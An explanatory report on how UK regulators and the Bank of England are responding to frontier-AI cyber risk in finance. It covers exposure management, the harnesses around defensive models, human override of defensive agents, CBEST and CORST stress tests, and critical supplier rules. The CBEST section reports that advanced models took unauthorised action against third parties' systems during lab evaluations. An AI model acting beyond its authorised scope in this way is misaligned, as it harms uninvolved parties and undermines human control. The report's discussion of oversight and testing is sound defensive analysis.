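The statement's wording is stronger for some measures than for others. Firms "should be able to" fix vulnerabilities at scale, but they only "should consider" AI-enabled defences and insurance. A bank can therefore follow the statement if it studies AI defences, decides against them and records good reasons, but it falls short if it cannot tell which of its vulnerabilities are urgent.

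### The effective practices of 19 November

By November the regulators could point to rising incident numbers. The FCA received 38 reports of cyber incidents in October 2026, according to Colliander (2026), in *Cyberattackerna mot banker rusar*. That was the second-highest monthly total in five years and 52% above the previous 18-month peak, in May 2025, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). This implies about 25 reports in May 2025. An extra 13 reports in one month is weak evidence of a trend, and the total doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

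In a Bank and FCA survey that Financial News cited, 88% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to affect their own risks moderately or strongly within two years. Vulnerability management and patching was the area where 64% said awareness of frontier AI had increased management attention most. However, Hodge (2026), in *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*, reported the FCA's concern that firms' existing controls cannot keep up.

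#### From periodic patching to exposure management

The regulators' main recommendation is that firms replace periodic patching with continuous exposure management. Traditional vulnerability management finds and fixes software flaws at intervals. Exposure management involves constant monitoring for anything an attacker could exploit, including wrong settings and gaps in security.

Simple arithmetic justifies the change of timing. If a bank scans its systems every 90 days, a flaw that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. That was tolerable when attackers needed weeks or months to exploit a new flaw. The regulators now say that advanced AI systems can let them do so within hours or days, so most of the harm would occur before the next scan.

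The wider scope also matters, because many routes into a bank involve no software flaw. For example, a team might leave an old test server connected to the internet. The server's administrator password might also work on a second machine, which can reach the payments network. If both machines are fully patched, a traditional scan would report nothing wrong, but an AI agent that tries every password on every machine could get into the payments network within hours.

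The regulators advise starting with external-facing systems and working inwards. This is sensible when a firm cannot check everything at once, since most intruders have to get in from outside. It offers less protection against an attacker who arrives through a supplier's connection or with an employee's stolen password. The Astra models started their Zero Energy runs with similar access, and the hardened machines inside did not stop them.

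#### What boards have to ask

The regulators describe cyber risk as "no longer a purely technical issue" and place responsibility for it with a firm's leaders. Boards should look for assurance that controls are well designed and will work during an incident. For example, a bank's policy might state that staff can cut off an infected part of the network within 30 minutes. The policy is evidence of the control's design, and the bank could test whether the control works by timing an unannounced exercise at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

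When an attack unfolds in hours, a board that meets every other month cannot approve each emergency shutdown, and even an urgent call may take half a day to arrange. The board therefore has to make most of its decisions in advance, including who may take a service offline, for how long and on what evidence. It can then review how that person used the power.

#### Tools and checks around a defensive model

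The regulators accept that many firms will want to look for their own weaknesses with the same models that attackers use. But they caution that access to advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence", as Financial News reported. One reason is that the models are non-deterministic, so a model may return different answers when given the same task twice.

This affects how a bank should read a clean result. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw each time it examines a program. One run would miss the flaw 30% of the time, and three independent runs would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. The true figure is higher because the runs are not fully independent. For example, a model that fails to understand an old programming language will fail on every run. Using a second model from a different developer, or a human specialist, would help more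 than a tenth run of the first.

Extra runs also produce more false alarms. The regulators want firms to validate the models' findings, and a good way to do this is to reproduce each supposed flaw on a copy of the system. This takes time, but without it engineers would try to fix flaws that don't exist, which would delay repairs to real ones.

The FCA had already published observations on this subject on 2 September, after talking to firms. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA used the term "harness engineering" for the environment, controls and processes around a model that make its output useful, safe and reliable. Firms had seen improvements in discovery and analysis, but the models were most effective with the right support. For a model that looks for flaws in a bank's systems, the harness might include an isolated copy of the network to work on, read-only credentials, a log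 of everything the model does, and the validation step. Two banks with the same model could get very different results depending on their harnesses, and a bank without one would also be giving a powerful hacking tool unrestricted access to its own network.

#### Human power to override

The regulators want human oversight of defensive AI to be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". The last condition rules out some arrangements that look like oversight. If an AI agent shuts down a server at 3 a.m. and an analyst reads about it at 9 a.m., the analyst had no chance to prevent the shutdown. An analyst who approves all 400 requests received in a night has little more influence over what the agent does.

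This is hard to reconcile with the May statement's suggestion of defences that match the speed of an AI-driven attack, since a human who approves each step slows the defence to human speed. A "risk-based" approach could help by matching human oversight to the harm a mistake would cause. A bank could let the agent disconnect a single laptop without approval, because a mistake would inconvenience one employee for an hour. Shutting down the payments platform would need a person's approval, because a mistake would cause the outage the bank is trying to prevent. For actions between these extremes, the agent might act at once and a person would have ten minutes to reverse the action. The bank should test that such actions can be undone before relying on this option.

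An attacker could exploit either setting. If the agent can disconnect machines without approval, the attacker can fake suspicious behaviour on many of them so that the bank's defences take down the service. If too many actions need approval, the attacker can flood the analyst with approval requests.

#### Shared defence

The regulators warned that AI-related cyber risks could threaten financial stability if they affect resources that many firms share. A bank can do little to reduce this risk by patching its own systems. If its AI model finds a flaw in a component that 300 other firms use, the bank protects the financial system by telling the component's maker and, at the right moment, the other firms. Telling everyone before a patch exists would also help attackers. In May the authorities had said they would work with the industry through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG),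 a forum where firms and authorities share information.

### When a fast fix causes the outage

Under the May statement, firms should fix vulnerabilities faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so". The main risk of faster fixing is a faulty update. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved, but impact tolerances still apply to such an outage.

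In the November practices, the regulators encourage automatic patching where feasible, particularly hot patching, which installs a fix without interrupting the service. Hot patching removes the planned downtime that makes banks wait for a quiet weekend. It does not make the patch more reliable, and a bank that installs a defective patch everywhere within a minute has less time to notice the problem than one that works through its machines overnight.

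In an invented example, a bank must decide whether to install a patch untested or spend four days testing it first. If the bank installs it untested, there is a 5% chance that payments stop for 3 hours. If an attacker exploits the flaw before the patch is installed, payments stop for 32 hours, as they did at the invented bank in the previous section.

| Situation | Chance of attack during testing | Expected outage if the bank tests first | Expected outage if it patches at once |
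|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers need weeks to exploit the flaw | 0.2% | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Attackers need days or hours | 2% | 38 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Same fast attackers, but the bank isolates the system while testing | 0.2% | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |

The two choices are equally good when the chance of an attack is about 0.5%. Faster attackers push the chance above that level for more and more flaws, which is why banks have reason to patch sooner. Isolating the system can lower the chance again, but this helps only if the bank can do it without stopping payments.

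Averages understate the case for speed in one respect. A 32-hour outage would exceed a 24-hour tolerance and a 3-hour outage would not, so a bank concerned with its regulatory duties should worry more about the rare long outage. But the table covers only one patch. If one patch in 1,000 stops payments, a bank that installs 40 a day can expect an outage about every 25 days. At 86 a day, the rate the invented bank needed to keep up with new vulnerabilities, it can expect one about every 12 days.

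The usual compromise is to install a patch on a few machines, watch them for an hour or so, and install it on the rest if nothing breaks, with a tested way to go back to the old version. This slows patching slightly but greatly reduces the damage a bad patch can do. A bank that can show it works this way would have a good answer if a supervisor asked why it moved so fast or why it waited an hour.

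### The consultation on cyber resilience guidance

The draft guidance of 19 November (FCA guidance consultation GC26/9) covers cyber risk generally. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, explains that the regulators intend it to clarify how existing rules apply to cybersecurity, not to add new ones. They consider it most relevant to firms regulated by both the PRA and the FCA, such as banks, building societies and insurers. They also advise payment institutions, electronic money institutions and UK recognised investment exchanges to read and implement it.

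Seers (2026) reports in *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years* that the proposals set out what regulators expect firms to do to prepare for, detect and recover from attacks. They also make boards responsible for cyber risk. Katharine Braddick, chief executive of the PRA, said that regulators need confidence in firms' controls as well as in their ability to "detect, contain and recover quickly". The draft therefore covers more than the operational resilience rules, which concentrate on keeping services within their tolerances after a disruption. For example, a bank with excellent backups but poor password management might satisfy much of SYSC 15A and still fall well short of the new guidance.

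Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, explained the choice of guidance by saying "Our response shouldn't always be more rules" and that firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like. Firms that ask for clarity usually get a more precise standard to be judged by, so some may come to regret asking.

In June 2026 the FCA consulted on a separate subject, how firms should assess their overall risks. It received eight responses and then issued final guidance, which comes into force on 25 October 2027, according to the FCA's *FG26/9*. The FCA will monitor how firms apply the guidance, including through its regular supervisory reviews. It would probably treat final guidance on cyber resilience similarly, and supervisors would then have a common text to use in every meeting.

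The regulators have to consider firms' objections to the draft guidance, but nobody has a formal opportunity to object to the AI practices, such as the advice on hot patching. In return, the practices carry less weight. Keeping them separate also lets the regulators revise them quickly, whereas guidance that takes a year to finalise would struggle to keep up with developments in AI. On 2 December, for example, less than two weeks after publication, UK regulators urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans for weaknesses in encryption because advances in AI had added to the uncertainty, as Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reported. They left the existing deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant encryption unchanged.

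The separation may not last in practice. If the final guidance tells firms to fix vulnerabilities in good time, supervisors will need some idea of how quickly that is when attackers use AI, and the November practices are the obvious place to look for it.

### How much force the documents have

In the May statement, the authorities wrote that firms "need to take action", but added in a footnote that the note "is not intended to introduce new expectations". The drafting partly resolves this apparent contradiction. The sentence containing "need" begins by referring to existing operational resilience rules and expectations, so the need comes from them. The footnote is attached to the next sentence, which introduces the five areas. Together, the two passages mean that firms already have a duty to deal with this threat and that the five areas describe how to do so.

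On one view, the statement creates no new duties. Its five areas are all familiar from the existing rules, which already required firms to map their suppliers, fix vulnerabilities and rehearse recovery. Hopkins describes the message as less about new requirements than about recalibrating existing approaches. There is also a constitutional argument for taking the footnote seriously. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA generally has to consult before it makes rules or issues general guidance about them. If a statement on a website could create a duty, the regulators could avoid consultation whenever they liked. A firm accused of breaching the statement could therefore reply that it imposes no duty.

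The opposing view is that the statement raised the standard without adding a duty. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, argues that the FCA's principles-based regime is turning into practical supervisory expectations on matters such as accountability, operational resilience and third-party risk. The statement's wording supports this view, because a firm that fixes vulnerabilities at the same speed as in 2025 has not become able to fix them "more quickly", even if that speed was acceptable then. Hopkins's note also has a headline about "heightened expectations", which suggests that its author saw no conflict between recalibration and a higher standard.

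The law firms' views warrant some caution, since the firms sell compliance advice and have a reason to make it sound urgent. But the second view does not depend on them. Many of the binding duties depend on what is appropriate or reasonable. Senior managers, for instance, can face personal action if they failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent a breach. What is reasonable depends on the danger and on what people knew about it.

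Suppose a bank allows 30 days to fix severe flaws in internet-facing systems, and an attacker gets in on day 12. In 2024, the bank could have argued that attackers rarely moved so fast and that many of its peers had similar deadlines. That argument is much weaker in December 2026, even though the rule has not changed, because attackers have become faster and the regulators have told every firm so in writing. The bank would have needed to speed up even without the statement, but now it can no longer say it did not know.

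Under its penalties manual, the FCA will not act against a firm for behaviour that it considers in line with guidance or supporting material current at the time, so following such material offers some protection. Under the FCA's former Enforcement Guide, which it replaced in 2025, the same material could also count against a firm. It could help show that the firm should have predicted that its conduct fell short, and an earlier warning to chief executives could justify a higher penalty. The joint statement from the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury closely resembles such a warning.

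In April 2026 the FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026) summarised what up to 140 firms had shared about recovery at scale, the security implications of AI, and insider risk. It disclaimed any additional expectations, as did the May statement and the September observations, and the November practices are also outside formal expectations. These disclaimers are accurate, but the publications have a cumulative effect, and a firm that ignored all four would find it hard to persuade an examiner that it had kept its defences under proper review.

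It is uncertain how far supervisors will enforce these expectations. The law firm BCLP's April briefing, *Cyber Resilience in Financial Services* (2026), argues that UK regulators have not yet used their full powers over weak cybersecurity and that this restraint is unlikely to last. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings of supervision and enforcement over failings that the FCA found at more than 200 firms. Those failings concern the use of AI generally, so they are relevant to cyber resilience mainly where a firm relies on a model in its own defences.

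Smaller firms will find the higher standard hardest to meet, because they often cannot afford separate recovery sites or specialist teams. The regulators said only that the principles behind the October 2025 practices would "in many cases" be relevant to firms beyond the large ones, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reported. A building society with six IT staff would have to buy round-the-clock monitoring from a supplier, which it would then have to manage as another third party. It can reasonably do less than a large bank, but it should record what it decided not to do and why.

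## The Bank of England's tests against frontier AI attacks

UK supervisors test firms as well as reading their self-assessments, because a recovery plan can look convincing and still fail the first time a bank uses it. During 2026 the Bank of England began adapting its tests to attackers who have frontier AI models.

| Test | Who takes part | What it can show | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
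| CBEST | One firm and the testers it hires | Whether skilled attackers can get in, and whether staff notice | Rebuilding after real damage |
| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) | Several large firms | How one firm's response affects the others | Whether systems would perform as firms predict |
| Industry simulation | Firms across the sector | Whether people can decide and communicate under pressure | Whether backups and workarounds function |
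| Authorities' exercise | Financial authorities | Whether the authorities would act together | What firms would do |

### CBEST, an attack on one firm

The Bank launched CBEST in 2014. It is a threat-led penetration test, meaning a controlled attack on a firm's live systems that imitates real attackers. In the first stage, initiation, the firm and its supervisors agree which important business services the testers will target. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test, so the security team responds as it would to a real intruder.

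In the threat intelligence stage, an accredited company studies which groups would plausibly attack the firm and what they could learn about it from outside, then writes attack scenarios based on its findings. A second accredited company carries out the penetration test, and the control group can stop it if a live service is in danger. If the testers get stuck, the control group may give them a password or a connection so that they can test the defences further in. The test has no pass mark, but at closure the firm writes a remediation plan and supervisors follow its progress.

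Other firms can use STAR-FS, a similar test with less direct involvement from regulators, or CQUEST, a questionnaire about their own defences.

Business Quarter reported that the Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. The banks' trade body, UK Finance, says the Bank is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS that emphasise disruption at several firms at once and shorter response times.

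The obvious change to the tests is to make the attacker faster. Human testers may spend weeks moving quietly through a bank's network, so a security team that catches them on the ninth day has done reasonably well. GPT-6.2 Astra, however, took over the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network in a median of 15.4 hours. The agentic tools that the NCSC saw in real attacks that autumn were also noisy. An updated test should therefore include a fast, noisy attacker as well as a slow, quiet one, because skill at catching one kind can coexist with weakness against the other.

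Letting an AI agent attack a bank would produce evidence that Zero Energy could not, because a bank has staff defending it. It would also be dangerous. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that advanced models took unauthorised action against third parties' systems during evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute. An agent that exceeded its authority in this way during a CBEST test could break into a supplier that never agreed to take part, or stop payments. Running the agent on a copy of the network avoids this risk but does not show how the bank's staff would react on an ordinary working day. A reasonable compromise is for human testers to use AI for individual steps and approve each step that touches a live system, though they are slower than the attacker they imitate.

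Even a perfect CBEST test has two gaps. Testers prove that they could corrupt a payment ledger but do not corrupt it, so the bank does not practise rebuilding it. They also attack only one bank while the others work normally.

### Why attacks on many firms at once worry the Financial Policy Committee

The second gap matters most to the Financial Policy Committee, which looks after the stability of the whole system. In the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the committee reasoned that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how much further the models improve, how quickly criminals get them, and how quickly firms speed up their repairs. Since all of these are uncertain, the committee described three scenarios.

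| Scenario | Attackers | Defenders | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Gain few new capabilities, which spread slowly | Find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant patching causes outages, and firms depend on a handful of AI providers |
| Middle case | Have better models, which still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets alone | Large firms adapt, but smaller firms and suppliers lag | A failure at a shared supplier disrupts many firms |
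| Worst case | Quickly get models with much stronger capabilities | Fall behind, so known flaws pile up | Attackers exploit the same flaws at many firms at once |

In the middle case, large banks do most things right, but the system is still at risk. An attacker could compromise a small software supplier that serves thirty banks. The supplier might also shut itself down as a precaution, and all thirty banks would lose the service even though none of them had been breached.

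Tests of single firms miss the risk of many banks failing at once, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any given week. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that at least five banks have outages in the same week is about one in 40 million. Now suppose half of each bank's risk comes from one supplier they all use. Each bank still has a 1% chance of an outage, so its own test results look the same. But there is now a 0.5% chance each week that all ten have outages together, or about once every four years.

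The committee expects much more frequent patching in every scenario, and the figures in the July report support this. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate. By 22 May, Anthropic had identified 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview but had disclosed only 1,596 of them, or 7%, to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest may be false alarms, but the gap suggests that checking and repair limit progress more than discovery does.

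Liz Oakes, a member of the committee, said in a speech that the NCSC had recorded more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. The threat was therefore already growing before the models that worried the committee in July, and these figures don't measure how much frontier AI has added to it.

The July report's main reassurance was that models had succeeded only against small, undefended networks, though the Bank cautioned firms not to assume such limits would last. Five months later, both Astra models had solved a hardened network, although nobody was defending that one either. This weakens the reassurance and moves the first of the committee's uncertainties, how far models improve, towards the worst case. It does not settle whether criminals will get such models soon, or how well firms will have adapted by then.

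The committee also asked whether the authorities should demand more of firms. Some services that are critical to financial stability may need a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service. Others may need the ability to do a "bare metal rebuild", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines in an isolated environment. The committee raised the possibility of more shared recovery arrangements too, since ten banks may spend far more building separate emergency payment systems than building one together. But a single attack could then disable the shared system for all of them.

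### The Financial Stability Board's letter

Andrew Bailey raised the same concern with G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter published on 31 August 2026. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. He called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. He asked financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin reported.

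According to *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bailey wrote to ministers that AI changes the speed, scale and economics of an attack. The Financial Policy Committee, which Bailey also chairs, had made the same point in July in nearly the same words, so the letter is weak evidence that a second body independently reached the same conclusion. The letter matters because it went to ministers, since a British bank can do little about a flaw in a foreign clearing house or an American cloud provider.

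### The sector-wide stress tests

The Bank of England's main tool for studying disruption that spreads between firms is a stress test called CORST. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* explains that the Bank invites all systemic firms to take part in rotation, and that participation is voluntary. The Bank also invites organisations it does not regulate to join as observers and advisers. In earlier rounds, called cyber stress tests, participants estimated the impact of an imagined disruption. In 2024 they also gave the Bank data and attended workshops to discuss their responses.

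The Bank can then compare the answers. Suppose four banks each plan to send urgent payments through the same stand-in provider, which has capacity for only one of them. Each plan would pass a review of that bank alone, so the problem only shows up when someone compares all four.

The 2022 test involved a disruption to retail payments that affected data integrity. It showed that firms need ways to reduce the harm from a missed payment, as well as other ways to deliver it. For example, a bank can extend credit to a customer until their delayed wages arrive. The test had no pass mark, but it led the Financial Policy Committee to revise its impact tolerance for payments, which changed what the authorities expect of every firm.

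The 2024 test covered wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. One finding concerned how firms disconnect from a bank that attackers have got into. Other firms may cut their links to the bank to protect themselves, but if they cut every link, even its safe payments stop. Firms need to know which connections they can keep open and at what risk. AI makes that decision harder because an intruder who moves in hours leaves less time to find out which links are safe. The Bank of England also concluded that firms needed to better understand their own part in keeping the system stable.

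The Bank launched the 2026 test in April, with a scenario in which a cloud provider and other third parties suffer disruption. It plans to publish the findings in summer 2027.

The 2027 test will be the first to include frontier AI. Business Quarter reported that the Bank had confirmed the plan in its November *Financial Stability Report*, and that it wants to learn how individual firms and the wider sector would respond and restore services. Few other details are public. If the usual terms apply, participants will be systemic firms that volunteer, and they will not be penalised for a poor result alone. But if the test shows that a bank cannot keep payments within its impact tolerance, the bank will have the same duties under the operational resilience rules as if its own scenario testing had shown this.

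In July the Bank wrote that such work would probably need to give more weight to simultaneous disruption at several firms, failures that spread through technology supply chains, and shorter response times. A good scenario would also let the attacker strike again during the rebuild, so participants cannot put all their staff on recovery.

The timetable is a serious weakness. If the 2027 test follows the same schedule as the 2026 one, the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2028. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so criminals could have models well beyond today's best before most firms read the findings. The Bank could reduce this risk by sharing early findings with firms during the test.

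Participation is voluntary, but few systemic banks would want to refuse the Bank, and firms may be more candid about their weaknesses when the exercise has no pass mark. The smaller suppliers in the committee's middle case are harder to reach, because the Bank can invite them only as observers or advisers.

### The exercises of autumn 2026

In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group ran SIMEX26, an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider. The Bank had aligned its 2026 stress test with this exercise. The combination is useful because a stress test gives firms months to estimate the damage, while a simulation makes them decide quickly with incomplete information.

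In the same month, on 20 October, a Google Cloud outage disrupted the online services of several UK banks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google Cloud outage hits U.K. banks* (2026). A real outage tests things that people in a simulation usually have to assume, such as whether a backup service starts when staff switch to it. Banks that took part in the simulation could learn a lot by comparing the two.

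The exercise planned for December is for the financial authorities. Business Quarter reported that they would examine how to coordinate their responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. When several firms are hit at once, the authorities have to decide which gets help first, and they may give conflicting advice. For example, a security agency might want a bank to disconnect from the payment system immediately, while the Bank of England wants it to stay connected until the end of the day so that other banks receive their money.

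Exercises can expose bad plans before a real attack. On 4 December, YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026) reported that Nikhil Rathi had called Britain unready after firms' plans failed in a simulated attack on cables and satellites. That scenario concerned physical infrastructure, but a bank that cannot cope without communications would have the same difficulty if an AI-driven attack disabled a telecoms company.

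Outside finance, the NCSC launched a Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme in November to help critical organisations test their defences (Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*).

### The Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum

The Bank also launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum in July 2026 so that firms can learn from one another how to use these models to defend themselves. According to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), the members are systemically important banks, building societies and market infrastructures in groups with UK headquarters. The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part. The Bank publishes the forum's main themes for other firms, without adding regulatory expectations.

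*Frontier AI* (Bank of England, 2026), the forum's paper of 2 September, covers the harness around a model. The FCA's observations of the same day also cover the harness, but the forum's paper is more technical and describes several design choices.

One approach is to use several AI agents, each looking for a different type of flaw, and have them check one another's findings before an engineer sees them. Another is to add a layer of software that sends each task to whichever model or tool does it best. This layer also makes it easier to replace a model if the firm loses access to it.

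Firms must also decide how much information to give the model. It finds more real flaws when it has access to a firm's source code and a description of its security. But anyone who took over the harness would then have a detailed guide to the firm's weaknesses and a tool for exploiting them. The Bank reports that firms are trying isolated or production-like environments because they generally consider it riskier to put the model directly into live networks.

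### Whether firms without the best models are at a disadvantage

In July 2026 only a few banks in Britain, mainly branches of American ones, had access to Claude Mythos, and the large domestic banks had no clear date for getting it. The Chinese-language article CFi.CN's *英国银行无缘顶级AI安全模型Mythos 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026) reports that Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed adviser on AI in banking, warned that Britain should build its own AI infrastructure and models and not rely entirely on American companies. The forum could not directly share the American branches' experience with British banks, because its members come from groups headquartered in the UK.

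Access probably matters less than Rees's warning suggests. The forum's paper concludes that the benefits may depend as much on the harness as on the model. A bank that already finds more flaws than it can fix gains little from a model that finds even more. When a software company uses a leading model to fix its product, every bank that installs the update benefits.

A better model can help a bank choose which flaws to fix first. Firms told the FCA that frontier models can combine several flaws rated low-severity into a workable attack. A bank that relies on a weaker model might leave those flaws until last, while an attacker with a stronger model could exploit them together.

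The disadvantage is probably greatest for large banks with old software that they wrote themselves, because no outside company will repair a payment engine that only one bank uses. A small building society that buys nearly all its software has less need to search for flaws and more need for staff to install its suppliers' fixes. The Financial Policy Committee recognised that smaller firms often lack such staff. It welcomed work by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, on a national cyber defence capability that would use advanced AI. Supervisors also have an interest in wider access, since CBEST testers will struggle to imitate attackers who use the best models unless they can use those models too.

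### The Treasury Committee's criticism

Before any of these plans existed, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in its January 2026 report on AI in financial services that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI. The committee, which scrutinises the financial authorities, accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

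The Bank rejected the description in a letter that the committee published in April. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said it was already analysing how AI investment and adoption were changing the financial system. It was also studying whether AI trading agents might "herd" by all selling at once and deepening a fall in prices. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* quotes Breeden as saying the Bank was working to add AI scenarios to "various forms of cyber and operational testing".

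The Bank kept that promise on cyberattacks when it announced the AI scenario for 2027, and it had already been running CBEST for more than a decade. The committee can fairly answer that the announcement came ten months after its report and that the test had still not begun. But in January no AI model had completed even the AI Security Institute's weakly defended test network, so urgency was harder to justify then than by the summer.

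The 2027 scenario does not fully meet the recommendation, because the committee asked about market shocks and CORST covers operational disruption. A test of trading agents would need different participants, such as hedge funds, and different data. In October the Bank was still considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

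## UK rules on critical suppliers and incident reporting

UK regulators oversee a few suppliers directly, under the critical third parties regime, because a stress test can show that ten banks rely on one supplier but doesn't help any of them repair that supplier's systems. From 18 March 2027 they will also collect standard reports from financial firms about serious incidents and about the suppliers those firms depend on.

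### Why a firm's own resilience is not enough

In October 2025 a failure in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services at several British banks. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage as evidence of how heavily UK finance depends on a few providers. The banks' engineers could not fix Amazon's systems. A bank with a second cloud provider could have moved some services there, but that provider may not have enough capacity if hundreds of customers switch to it at once.

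A shared software library causes a different problem because each bank can patch its own copy but has to wait for its suppliers to patch the copies inside their products.

Banks that use the same AI model are exposed to the same weaknesses in it. For example, if twenty banks use one model to detect intrusions and it fails to recognise a new type of attack, all twenty could miss that attack at the same time, while their monitoring screens show the tool working normally. The developer can also change the model's behaviour for every customer at once with an update.

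Oakes described three ways an operational incident can spread: operational contagion, financial contagion and loss of confidence. If a cloud failure stops one bank's payments, firms that use that bank's services may have to stop work too. Other banks may run short of money because payments they were expecting haven't arrived. Customers of a healthy bank may withdraw their savings because they can't tell whether it will be next.

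A single bank has little power to prevent this, since it provides a tiny share of a cloud company's revenue and sees little of how the company's systems work. HM Treasury (2024) traces the regime to the Financial Policy Committee, which has monitored this risk since 2017. In 2021 the committee concluded that, without more direct oversight, growing reliance on a few providers could increase risks to stability.

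### Which suppliers the Treasury has designated

Section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives the Treasury the power to designate suppliers as critical third parties, as Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) explains. The Treasury may designate a supplier if it believes that failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and how many and what types of firms use them. The Act has no size threshold, and the supplier can be outside the UK.

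The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the regulators but can designate a supplier without one, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. It can also remove a designation.

By early December 2026 the Treasury had designated nine companies as critical third parties. The first four designations took effect on 13 July, and *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported the other five on 17 November.

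| Company designated | Date | Main business with financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | July | Cloud computing |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | July | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Ltd | July | Cloud computing and software |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | July | Cloud computing and databases |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | November | Aladdin, a platform for managing investments |
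| Bloomberg L.P. | November | Market data and trading tools |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | November | Payment software |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | November | Processing of securities trades |
| Form3 UK Limited | November | Payment processing |

The government expects the number of suppliers designated as critical to stay small. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) counted 19 providers under the similar regime in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

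The Treasury designates a legal entity, which may not be the one that runs the machines. For instance, Amazon's designated company is in Luxembourg, but the 2025 outage began in Virginia. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports similar doubts about the EU's list. The parent company's engineers decide when to install an update, even if the subsidiary has promised to manage its dependence on the parent.

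### What designated suppliers have to do

The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025 and bind a supplier as soon as the Treasury designates it. They include six fundamental rules, which require a supplier, among other things, to act with due skill and care, manage its risks effectively and be open with the regulators. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares these six rules to the high-level principles for financial firms.

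More detailed requirements cover governance, the supplier's own supply chain, cyber resilience, changes to systems, mapping, incidents and ending services. The supplier has three months from designation to submit a first self-assessment and twelve months to map its systemic services. For suppliers designated in July 2026, those periods end in October 2026 and July 2027.

A supplier also has to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service and test whether it can stay within that level. This limit need not match any bank's impact tolerance. Suppose a cloud company sets a limit of 12 hours. The invented bank from earlier sections has a 24-hour tolerance for payments and needs 14 hours after the cloud returns to check its ledger. If the cloud outage lasts the full 12 hours, the cloud company meets its limit, but the bank takes 26 hours to recover and misses its tolerance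 by 2 hours.

When a serious incident occurs, the supplier has to notify the regulators and the affected firms. It sends an initial report promptly, updates it as the facts change and explains the cause in a final report. An early notice could save a bank hours of searching its own systems for a fault.

A flaw that nobody has exploited is harder to classify. If a cloud company's AI model finds a way for one customer to read another's data, nothing has yet gone wrong, so the company may have no incident to report. The duty of openness probably still requires it to tell the regulators about the flaw.

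The regulators can demand information, issue directions and require a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (Compare the Cloud, 2026) lists these reviews among the new obligations. If a supplier breaches the rules, the regulators can publicly censure it or restrict its business with financial firms. Such a restriction would be very hard to use against a large cloud company, because stopping its services would cause the disruption that the regime aims to prevent.

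### What stays with the bank

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that firms remain responsible for due diligence, risk management and contingency planning even after a supplier is designated. Designation is not an endorsement, so a bank cannot cite it as proof that a supplier is safe.

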